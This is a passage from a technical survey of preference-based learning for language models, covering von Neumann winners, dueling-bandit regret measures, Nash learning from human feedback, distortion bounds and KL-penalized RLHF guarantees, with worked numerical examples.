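An option drawn from $w$ then beats any fixed opponent at least half the time on average. Such a mixture always exists. In a game where two players each choose a mixture and one's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a value that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold them to. The game is the same for both players, so neither can guarantee a positive average gain, and the value must be zero. The first player therefore has a mixture that no opponent can beat on average.

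In the 90% cycle, the von Neumann winner is the uniform mixture, which beats each script with an average probability of $(0.5+0.9+0.1)/3=0.5$. Copying B only splits B's one-third share between the copies. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

For a system that answers many prompts, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an option and average the results of its duels over prompts. A policy can therefore win half of its duels overall while losing most of those on one kind of question.

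### Christiano's argument for the equilibrium

In 2015, two years before the robot experiments, Paul Christiano defended the same solution in the blog post *Optimizing with comparisons*. He found it easier to compare two actions than to rate one alone, because his ratings depended on what the system could do and what the alternatives were.

He proposed treating $C(a,b)$ as the payoff of a zero-sum game in which one learner plays both sides. The learner samples two actions from its current policy and adjusts the policy as if only the first action could change. If this process converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, which is a von Neumann winner. If $C(a,b)$ is the difference in utility between $a$ and $b$, the procedure maximises utility.

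Christiano thought this was the only solution that could be sensible when the available information consists of comparisons, though he added that this did not make it sensible. He accepted it mainly because nothing "reliably outperforms" a response in the equilibrium's support, which is the set of responses that have positive probability. He claimed that if $x$ is in the support and $y$ is another response, there is a third response $z$ for which $C(x,z)>C(y,z)$.

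The claim is nearly right. Let $C(y,w)$ be the average lead of $y$ over a response drawn from the equilibrium $w$. No response can beat $w$ on average, so $C(y,w)\le 0$ for every $y$. The equilibrium ties with itself, so the average of $C(x,w)$ over the responses $x$ in its support is zero. Since none of these numbers is positive, each must be zero. Therefore,

$$\sum_z w(z)\big[C(x,z)-C(y,z)\big]=C(x,w)-C(y,w)\ge 0.$$

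At least one term in the sum must be zero or positive, which gives a $z$ with $C(x,z)\ge C(y,z)$.

The strict inequality requires excluding ties. If no $z$ satisfies it, every term in the sum is zero, including the term for $z=x$, so $C(y,x)=C(x,x)=0$ and $y$ ties with $x$. Christiano's claim therefore holds as he stated it if no two responses tie exactly. If ties are allowed, an exact duplicate is a counterexample, because it has the same lead as the original over every response.

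Ties between duplicate responses are harmless, but other ties are not. Suppose $x$ ties with both $y$ and $u$, and $y$ beats $u$. Always showing $x$ is then an equilibrium, even though $y$ does at least as well as $x$ against every opponent and better against $u$.

### What the equilibrium allows

The 90% cycle has no ties between different scripts, so the claim applies in full. Script C beats A 90% of the time, but it isn't a reliable improvement because it beats B only 10% of the time, while A beats B 90% of the time. Every script in the mixture satisfies Christiano's condition, yet a user who sees any one of them would prefer some other available script 90% of the time.

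No alternative beats a Condorcet winner more than half the time. A von Neumann winner gives the same assurance only for the mixture as a whole. The user sees individual scripts drawn from the mixture, and each of them can be easy to beat.

The equilibrium mixture can also favour a weak response. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the lead (win rate minus loss rate) between the other two. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A only 55% of the time. The leads are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so A and C each get 47% and B gets 6%. If C is a script that looks polished but doesn't run, while A and B both work, users get the failing script nearly half the time.

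If all three responses in the cycle are unacceptable, so is every response shown at equilibrium. Christiano's argument concerns whether a response can be improved upon, but an acceptable response may still have room for improvement, and a useless one may be impossible to improve upon.

### Best-response regret

When there is no Condorcet winner, a developer could measure a learner's progress against the von Neumann winner. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* redefines weak and strong regret this way. However, in the 90% cycle the von Neumann winner is the uniform mixture, and every script ties with it. A learner that always shows A in both slots therefore has no regret of either kind, even though C would beat both of its responses 90% of the time.

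In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy use a stricter benchmark, the best reply to what the learner is doing in that round. Their best-response regret is

$$R_{\text{BR}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{q}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_t(q,a_t)+C_t(q,b_t)\big],$$

where $q$ is any mixture of responses and the expectation covers the learner's random choice of $a_t$ and $b_t$. The learner that always shows A now has a regret of 0.8 per round, because $q$ can be C. A learner that draws both scripts from the uniform mixture has none.

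The benchmark can depend on the learner's probabilities but not on the scripts the learner draws. If it could depend on the draws, no algorithm could keep regret low in this cycle. The hardest pair to beat is two different scripts, such as A and B. Against that pair, A would tie with itself and would beat B 90% of the time, for an average win probability of 70%. Every round would therefore add at least 0.2 to regret in win-probability units, or 0.4 in leads.

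Best-response regret averages over the two displayed responses. Suppose the first slot shows A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, while the second shows C two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Across both slots, A, B and C appear equally often, so regret is zero. But C would beat the first slot's response 63% of the time. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for each slot can assign the two responses to the slots at random.

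Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, uses a regression method to predict the result of each duel from the context and the two options. If one of $F$ candidate functions gives the true win probabilities, MinMaxDB's best-response regret with $K$ options over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT\log F}$. With ten options and a million candidate functions, the average regret per round is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million, up to a constant factor.

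The guarantee depends on the true function being among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy say that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear best-response regret without it. Dudík and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing the learner with the single policy in a given set that would have done best against it over all rounds. They run two copies of a bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, against each other. The regret has the optimal order, but the algorithm must store and update a weight for every policy, which is impractical for a large set.

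Saha and Krishnamurthy's regression method must also update its predictions after every duel. In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Schapire instead use offline regression, which fits a model to stored data and is often more practical for complex models. They obtain best-response regret of order $K\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For options that vary continuously, the order is $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the problem.

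### When regret counts only one policy

Some recent work on language models measures only one of the two policies that generate the pair. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each response has a feature vector $\phi$, and the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\phi_1^\top\Theta\phi_2)$. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $\phi_1^\top\Theta\phi_2$, and the model allows cycles. With two features, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart produce the 90% cycle if $\Theta$ has zeros on the diagonal and $2.54$ and $-2.54$ off it.

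Their measure, regularized max-regret, adds up how far the first policy $\hat\pi_t^1$ falls short of an even result against its strongest opponent:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\tfrac12-\min_{\pi}J(\hat\pi_t^1,\pi)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the first policy's win probability, adjusted by a penalty on each policy (typically for moving away from the reference policy). The second policy $\hat\pi_t^2$ doesn't appear in the formula. Lee and colleagues justify this by saying the learner needs only the first policy in the end, which is the one developers deploy.

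In their Greedy Sampling algorithm, the first policy is the equilibrium of the currently estimated game, and the second is an exploration policy that covers a wide range of responses. They suggest using several language models or different sampling temperatures to get this variety. The algorithm's max-regret can grow as slowly as the square of $\log T$. But if 30% of the exploration policy's responses are unacceptable, it will produce about 3,000 unacceptable responses in 10,000 rounds and about 300,000 in a million. This may be fine when paid annotators read the pairs, but it would be a poor design for a chatbot that asks its users to choose.

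Lee and colleagues also analyse Explore-Then-Commit, an algorithm in which both slots use the exploration policy for a fixed number of rounds and then switch to the same estimated equilibrium. The researchers chose this design for problems with many features and few comparisons, not to protect the second response. Its bound grows faster, as $\sqrt T$ or $T^{2/3}$ depending on how long exploration lasts, but it could still be the better choice for someone who cares about both responses. If exploration lasts $T^{2/3}$ rounds, it takes up 10,000 of a million rounds, and after that the second response is as good as the first on average.

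They also define a regret for both policies that measures each against its own strongest opponent. It is zero only if both are equilibrium policies, so it would be nonzero in the earlier example, where the slots are unequal but best-response regret is zero. Neither measure uses an acceptability threshold.

### Nash learning and self-play

Munos and colleagues brought the equilibrium approach to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), though Wang and colleagues were the first to consider this form of learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. Because the preference model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle.

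Training then looks for the equilibrium of a game between two policies. The first policy's payoff is

$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the two penalties give the game a unique equilibrium because they make the payoff strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second. In the earlier example with ties, always showing $x$ was one of several equilibria, but with the penalties there is only one.

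The penalty also keeps some bad responses in the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$. Maximising the payoff against $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

Because $P$ lies between 0 and 1, a response keeps at least a fraction $e^{-1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy, however badly it does. With $\beta=0.5$, a bad response that the reference policy generates 10% of the time still appears at least 1.35% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, that minimum is below one in 200,000.

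Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a geometric mixture of its current and initial versions, which multiplies powers of their probabilities and rescales the result. They proved that the final policy converges to the equilibrium when the algorithm can store a separate probability for every response. They also adapted the algorithm to neural networks and tested it on summarising texts from the TL;DR dataset.

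Swamy and colleagues return to having one learner play both sides. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the learner generates several outputs, a preference model or a rater compares them, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. They prove that a second learner is unnecessary, because if two copies of the same algorithm start out identical and play each other, they receive identical losses and remain identical. If the algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is $R$, the average of its policies is within $2R/T$ of a von Neumann winner, measured by its worst average lead.

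The main test of SPO on cyclic preferences used three groups choosing among three options. Each group had consistent preferences, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. As the group sizes varied, SPO stayed very close to the exact von Neumann winner, which was computed for each set of sizes. A method that kept updating a reward model with new comparisons typically ended up choosing a single option almost every time.

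They also trained a simulated four-legged robot. One trajectory beat another if it ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of the other's, or if both ended in the same slice and it ended farther out. No direction was best, and the robot's end position circled as training continued. The average over training therefore resembled the equilibrium, but the policy at any moment favoured one direction, which another policy could beat.

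The guarantee covers only the average policy, but the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data. A developer who released one policy from the robot's training run could therefore choose one that loses almost every time to a particular opponent. Swamy and colleagues mention another algorithm, Optimistic Mirror Descent, whose final policy converges, but it remains an open question how to achieve this when the learner sees only the results of individual duels.

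When there was a true reward function, SPO matched or improved on the reward-model method. With randomly flipped labels, it did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. The experiments did not include language models. That would require several responses to every prompt, since responses to different prompts can't share one pool of opponents.

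Swamy and colleagues' second argument against reward models is that when users are evenly split between two answers, a tiny error in the scores can lead a policy to give everyone the same answer. But the equilibrium without a penalty has the same problem. If an estimated win probability is 50.1% instead of 50%, the favoured answer becomes a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium puts all its probability on that answer.

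### Average utility when raters differ

A von Neumann winner does well in comparisons, but that doesn't show how useful it is to the people who made the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues study its usefulness with a model in which each user has their own utility, between 0 and 1, for each response. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b[u(x)-u(y)]\big)$, where a larger $b$ means that choices follow utilities more closely. With $b=5$, a user almost always picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

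They define the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The ratio refers to the worst possible population and an unlimited number of comparisons. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(b)=\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

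For $b=5$, this is about 2.5. Suppose 20% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80% give A 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes against it 62% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also evenly matched. The comparisons therefore don't show that A's average utility is 0.2 while every other response's is 0.08. With many responses, a learner is unlikely to pick A by chance.

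Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. Its policy wins at least half the time on average against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the win probability above and below with straight lines to convert this win rate into the bound $D(b)$ on the ratio of average utilities. The guarantee doesn't depend on how close the policy must stay to the reference policy, or on which pairs the raters saw, as long as every pair had some chance of being compared.

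Reward-model training has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is at most $D(b)^2$, or about 6.4 for $b=5$, if developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. For large $b$, its worst-case distortion is at least about $b$, roughly twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as reward-model training in this setting. When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$.

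In a numerical version of their construction, $b=10$ and one user in 5,000 gives Y a utility of 1 and X and Z a utility of 0. Everyone else gives Z a utility of 1, X 0.1 and Y 0. The raters nearly always compare X or Y with Z, and almost always choose Z. Y wins 0.025% of its comparisons and X wins 0.022%, so the reward model scores Y above X.

Now suppose the reference policy generates X and Y equally often and never generates Z. The trained policy can generate only X and Y, and training with the reward model shifts it towards Y. Y's average utility is 0.0002, about 1/500 of X's. Nash learning compares X and Y directly and selects X, which wins 73% of the time. The failure depends on a mismatch between the responses in the training pairs and those the policy can generate. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether reward-model training can do as badly when the pairs come from the reference policy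 itself.

The distortion of reward-model training can be unlimited, even for a fixed $b$, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes and shows new and highly ranked language models more often than others. The top model in such a ranking could be far less useful to the average user than a model ranked below it.

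Distortion is a ratio, so it requires a meaningful zero for utility, which comparisons alone can't supply. Even with that zero, a good distortion bound doesn't guarantee acceptable responses. With $b=5$, Nash learning guarantees 39% of the best possible average utility. If the best policy averages 0.8 and the acceptability threshold is 0.4, the guarantee is only 0.32. In the first example, a learner that somehow identified A and showed it in both slots would maximise average utility, but the 80% of users who get nothing from A would find both responses unacceptable.

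## Guarantees for language-model responses

Double Thompson Sampling keeps a win-loss record for every pair of options, which a chatbot can't do when prompts rarely repeat. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a new prompt $x_t$ in each round, shows two responses, and uses the comparison to improve a utility function that covers all prompts. The utility function gives every prompt a best response, so average regret can replace best-response regret. The usefulness of a bound on average regret depends on the assumptions about the utility function and on which of the two responses the regret includes.

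### Linear utility

The simplest assumption is that utility is linear in known features. Each response has a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers, perhaps produced by a pretrained language model, and

$$r(x,y)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle,$$

where the hidden weights $\theta^*$ are the same for every prompt.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result of a comparison depends only on the difference $z=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$. If two scripts differ only in their comments, comparing them helps the learner estimate how much comments matter and nothing else. The learner estimates the weights by logistic regression and records the directions it has tested in a matrix $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$. With high probability, its estimate of the utility difference between $a$ and $b$ is then off by at most

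$$\beta_t\,\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\|_{V_t^{-1}},\qquad \|z\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}.$$

The norm is small for directions that the learner has tested often, and $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that matters a great deal.

Saha's algorithm MaxInP (2021) shows how this leads to a guarantee for both responses. For each prompt, it keeps every response that could still be the best, given the error bounds, and shows the two kept responses whose utility difference is most uncertain. Let $w_t$ be the norm for that pair, and let $a_t$ be one of its members. Because the algorithm kept $a_t$, the estimated lead of the best response $y_t^*$ over $a_t$ is no larger than the error bound. The true lead can exceed the estimate by at most the same amount, so

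$$d_t(a_t)\le 2\beta_t\,\|\phi(x_t,y_t^*)-\phi(x_t,a_t)\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le 2\beta_t w_t.$$

The last step holds because $y_t^*$ is also among the kept responses, and no kept pair is more uncertain than the displayed pair. The same argument applies to the other response, so $2\beta_tw_t$ bounds the larger of the two shortfalls as well as their mean.

Showing a pair adds its direction to $V_t$, which reduces later uncertainty about similar pairs. A standard lemma limits the sum of $w_t^2$ to order $d\log T$, whichever pairs the learner picks. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of $w_t$ is then at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Multiplying by $\beta_t$ gives a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

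Li, Zhao and Gu prove in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, where the feature vectors of the available responses fill an entire ball. They also cite a result by Saha that the worst-case bound has the same order no matter how many responses the user picks a favourite from.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret bound of $d\sqrt T$ with $d = 10$ features limits average regret to 0.1 per round after $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. With 4,096 features, reaching 0.1 takes about 1.7 billion rounds. If each prompt has only $K$ candidate responses, some algorithms achieve a bound of $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, which for 1,000 candidates lowers the number of rounds needed to about 2.8 million.

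Li and colleagues' own algorithm instead draws two sets of weights independently, each from a distribution that favours weights consistent with past comparisons, and shows the response that scores highest under each. Ordinary Thompson sampling of this kind can have more regret than necessary in the worst case, so the "Feel-Good" version gives extra probability to weights under which some response to an earlier prompt would have clearly beaten the one in the other slot.

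Li and colleagues' method doesn't reserve either response for exploration. Once the comparisons leave little doubt about the weights, its two draws of the weights nearly agree and usually lead to equally good responses. Algorithms based on confidence bounds, by contrast, often favour pairs whose features are far apart. Li and colleagues prove an expected average regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for their method, and on synthetic data it had much lower regret than MaxInP and three other confidence-bound algorithms.

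### Neural and kernel versions

The quality of an answer probably isn't a linear function of fixed features, so Verma and colleagues replace the linear function with a neural network trained on the comparisons. The first response has the highest estimated utility. The second has the highest total of estimated utility and a bonus for differing from the first in ways that earlier pairs haven't tested. Another version of the algorithm chooses the second response by drawing each candidate's lead over the first from a normal distribution and taking the candidate with the highest draw.

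Average regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many independent directions the network has to learn. The regret is sublinear only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, which Verma and colleagues have to assume.

The proof also assumes a very wide network, because it treats the network as almost linear in its parameters. The error from this approximation falls with the sixth root of the width and grows with $T^{4/3}$. The proof needs an error of order $1/T$, which requires a width of about $T^{14}$ if all other constants are 1. For 10,000 rounds, that is $10^{56}$ units per layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any network that could be built, and the only support for using the method in practice comes from its experiments on synthetic data.

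In *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause instead use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. They assume that the utility function has a bounded norm in the space the kernel defines, so similar responses have similar utilities. They set the missing constant by convention, because finding the best response doesn't require it.

The MaxMinLCB algorithm chooses the pair of responses as the outcome of a game between a leader and a follower. Both use a cautious estimate of the leader's chance of winning, which is the estimated probability minus its margin of error. The follower picks the opposing response that minimizes this estimate, and the leader picks the response that maximizes that minimum.

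Suppose A beats B with an estimated probability of 0.60, give or take 0.15, and beats C with an estimated probability of 0.80, give or take 0.05. The learner can rule out C, because even its most favourable estimate against A is only 0.25. The cautious estimate is 0.45 for A against B and 0.25 for B against A, so the leader picks A and the follower picks B. If more comparisons narrow the margin between A and B to 0.09, the cautious estimate for A against B rises to 0.51. The follower's best reply is then A itself, which wins exactly half the time, and the user sees A twice from then on. The exploratory response is always the strongest plausible rival, which is good for the quality of the second response.

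The bound on average regret, in win-probability units, is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much can be learned about the utility function from $T$ comparisons. For the widely used Matérn kernels, $\gamma_T$ is of order $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\nu$ is the smoothness of the utility function. The resulting bound is sublinear only if $2\nu>d$, although Pásztor and colleagues describe it as sublinear. With 32 features and $\nu=2.5$, the exponent of $T$ in the bound is about 1.36, which makes it weaker than the trivial bound, which is linear in $T$.

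Those 32 features come from their test on Yelp data, in which each algorithm recommended 275 restaurants to 20 users. Over 2,000 rounds, MaxMinLCB had a regret of 175, Ailon and colleagues' MultiSBM had 199, and MaxInP had 409. MaxInP kept exploring for longer because it shows the most uncertain pair. MaxMinLCB's average regret was lower than MultiSBM's on four of the eight problems and higher on the other four, although Pásztor and colleagues write that MaxMinLCB consistently outperformed the alternatives. The four problems where its regret was lower include Yelp and several functions with many local peaks, so it may still be the better choice for hard problems.

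### The constant in the bounds

All these learners have to infer utility differences from win probabilities, and this is difficult where the logistic curve is nearly flat. The reciprocal of the curve's slope, usually written $\kappa$, is the factor $1/(p(1-p))$ from Sun and colleagues' error bound. At a utility difference of $z$ it equals

$$\kappa(z)=e^{z}+2+e^{-z}.$$

| Utility difference | Probability that the better response wins | $\kappa$ |
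|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

Allowing for differences up to 5 typically multiplies the regret bound by about 150, even if most of the pairs shown are closely matched. Since regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, offsetting a factor of 150 takes 22,500 times as many rounds.

Part of this factor comes from the proofs. Lopsided matches also have less random variation, since the same response nearly always wins. After $n$ duels, the standard error of the estimated utility difference is $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$. With 10,000 duels, it is 0.02 for an even match and 0.12 when the utilities differ by 5. The error is therefore six times as large, although $\kappa$ is 38 times as large. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) uses this lower variation to improve the bound of Verma and colleagues from order $\kappa\tilde d\sqrt T$ to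 $\tilde d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which cuts the factor from 150 to about 12.

Verma and colleagues avoid large values of $\kappa$ by assuming that utilities lie between −1 and 1. This keeps $\kappa$ below 10, but it also means that the best response can beat the worst at most 88% of the time. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) objects that one language-model response often beats another almost every time, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires a large range of utilities. The bounds grow exponentially with that range and become useless. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this exponential growth was unavoidable, but the paper presents its algorithm, SE-POPO, as the first to avoid it.

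The usual way to avoid the exponential factor is to measure regret in preferences instead of utilities. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a series of later methods that do this. A response with utility 5 below the best then has a regret of 0.493, and one 20 below has a regret of 0.5, so the learner never has to distinguish between them.

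This trade is reasonable for a developer who wants to limit how many responses are unacceptable, but not for one who also needs to limit how bad they are. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) notes that removing the exponential factor from the main term of the regret was still an open problem for general classes of utility functions in September 2026.

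### Regret with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The regret in most recent theory for language models is the shortfall on the RLHF objective $J$, penalty included, with the true utility in place of the reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_t)\big].$$

The policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $J$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$, where $\eta=1/\beta$. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends on the response's utility and then rescales, so it doesn't always pick the best response.

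Suppose the reference policy gives an acceptable response, worth 1, 10% of the time and an unacceptable one, worth 0, the other 90%. If $\eta=2$, the best policy gives an acceptable response with probability

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{0.1\,e^{2}+0.9}\approx 0.45.$$

A learner that has found this policy has zero regret, yet 55% of its responses are unacceptable. If it draws the two responses independently, both are acceptable in 20% of pairs and neither is acceptable in 30%.

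By this measure, a policy that always gives an acceptable response does worse than the untrained reference policy. Its expected utility is 1, but its penalty is $\tfrac12\ln 10$, or about 1.15, so its value is −0.15. The reference policy has a value of 0.10, and the best policy has 0.25. Over 10,000 rounds, the policy that always gives an acceptable response would therefore accumulate a regret of almost 4,000. Under ordinary average regret, it would have none, and the policy with zero penalized regret would have about 5,500.

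The penalty does make learning faster. In an ordinary bandit, an estimation error can make the learner switch to a different response, so its loss is proportional to the error. The errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, so their sum grows like $\sqrt T$. With the penalty, a small error in the estimated utility only shifts some probability. Because $\pi^*$ maximizes a smooth function, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink like $1/t$, so their sum grows like $\log T$.

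*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus. In every round, the learner computes the best policy for its current estimate of the utilities, then draws the first response from that policy and the second from the reference policy. With utilities between 0 and 1, no policy that could be optimal makes a response more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so samples from the reference policy eventually cover the responses that any such policy is likely to produce.

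Their regret measures only the first response. In the example, the second response is unacceptable 90% of the time no matter how long the learner runs. As a result, both responses are acceptable in only 4.5% of pairs, even after the learner has found $\pi^*$.

The bound of Wu and colleagues also contains a factor called the eluder dimension, which measures how long a class of functions can keep producing surprises in new situations and may be very large for complex models. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove this factor in a paper from September. For the same algorithm and under the Bradley-Terry model, they prove a regret of order

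$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate utility functions and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. They prove a similar bound with $e^{3\eta}$ for preferences that may be cyclic. The second response still comes from the reference policy, and the regret still leaves it out.

The bound's exponential dependence on $\eta$ is a problem for anyone who wants acceptable responses. To raise the acceptable share of $\pi^*$ from 45% to 99% in the example, $\eta$ has to increase from 2 to about 6.8, which raises $e^{2\eta}$ from 55 to roughly 800,000. Li and Yan (2025) mention in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, did best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to an $\eta$ of 50 to 100. At $\eta=50$, the best policy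 in the example is almost always acceptable, but $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{43}$, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

Wang and colleagues propose optimistic algorithms for weak penalties. Their bounds avoid the exponential term but again depend on the eluder dimension. In a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and directly observed rewards, greedy sampling had lower regret than the optimistic method when $\eta$ was small or moderate, but higher regret when $\eta$ was large. Wu and colleagues, whose simulations used comparisons and $\eta=1$, found little difference between the two approaches.

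### When one policy explores for the other

Some methods choose the two responses for different purposes. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a main agent writes the first response using the best policy for the current utility estimates. A second policy, the enhancer, writes the other response and looks for answers whose utility relative to the main agent's is most uncertain. The method limits how far the enhancer may move from the main agent based on how much information the move could provide. The second response should therefore become more like the first as uncertainty falls, which doesn't happen with a fixed reference policy.

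*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) keeps this division but has the main agent play the equilibrium of an estimated preference model, so the method can handle cyclic preferences. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) applies the idea to math problems that take several turns. A poor second attempt does little harm in that setting because no user is waiting for the answer.

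The enhancer is hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler procedure in their experiments. The main policy generates several candidates, and the best one becomes the second response. This substitute for exploration tends to make the second response better than the first.

Li and Yan show that three recent algorithms that explore through optimism can each choose uninformative pairs. All three handle the missing constant by measuring utility relative to the average response of a fixed "calibration" policy, and they favour responses that might be much better than that average. In one of them, VPO, both responses come from the current policy.

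Li and Yan show how this can fail in a case with three responses, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. VPO starts by choosing among them at random, and the calibration policy mostly gives A. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include A. That comparison provides no information about how B and C compare with A, so VPO's optimism favours B and C. It then shows them again, which still provides no information about A.

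With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, and both responses compared in each of those rounds have utility 0. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest utility the algorithm allows. This period lasts about 11,000 rounds if $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, and more than 240 million if it is 20.

The other two algorithms, XPO and SELM, compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. They fail in a different case, when the reference policy nearly always writes a terrible response. The current policy's response then wins almost every comparison, so the learner can't find out which of two much better responses is best. Li and Yan prove that if good responses are rare enough under the reference policy, the loss can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of utilities. The loss they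 prove is small, at 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64. The more serious problem for the quality of the pair is that the second response is terrible in nearly every round.

Their remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, which they also use for calibration. Regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. This rate is $T^{2/3}$ when $\beta=1$ and approaches $\sqrt T$ as $\beta$ approaches zero.

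Li and Yan define regret for the current policy only, but their design extends the guarantee to both slots. Each policy generates one response in the round it is introduced and another in the next, so the total regret of the two slots is about twice the regret Li and Yan bound. With $\beta=0$ there is no penalty, and the guarantee applies to ordinary average regret.

However, the theorem covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts, and for $\beta=0$ the bound grows with the square of the list's length. For ten responses with utilities between 0 and 1, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 1.7 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

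| Method | First response | Second response | What the regret covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Best under one random draw of the weights | Best under another draw | Both |
| Verma and colleagues | Highest estimated utility | Highest estimate plus a bonus | Both |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Best cautious choice | Its strongest plausible rival | Both |
| Wu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Current policy | Reference policy | First only, with a penalty |
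| Li and Yan | Previous policy | Current policy | Current policy, and so in effect both, with a penalty unless $\beta=0$ |

### Raters who are wrong or see too little

All these bounds define regret by the utility that the raters' choices reveal. Random rating errors do limited harm, because the better response still wins more often and the learner just needs more comparisons to find it. Deliberately false labels are worse because they can all be biased in the same direction.

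*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) describes the typical guarantee for ordinary bandits, with click fraud as one application. If $C$ is the total corruption, a good algorithm has its usual regret plus a term proportional to $C$. A learner probably can't avoid such a term, since an attacker who reverses the first $C$ labels can make the worse option look better for that long.

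*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves a bound for dueling bandits with a fixed list of options, a Condorcet winner and limited corruption. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies the version with prompts.

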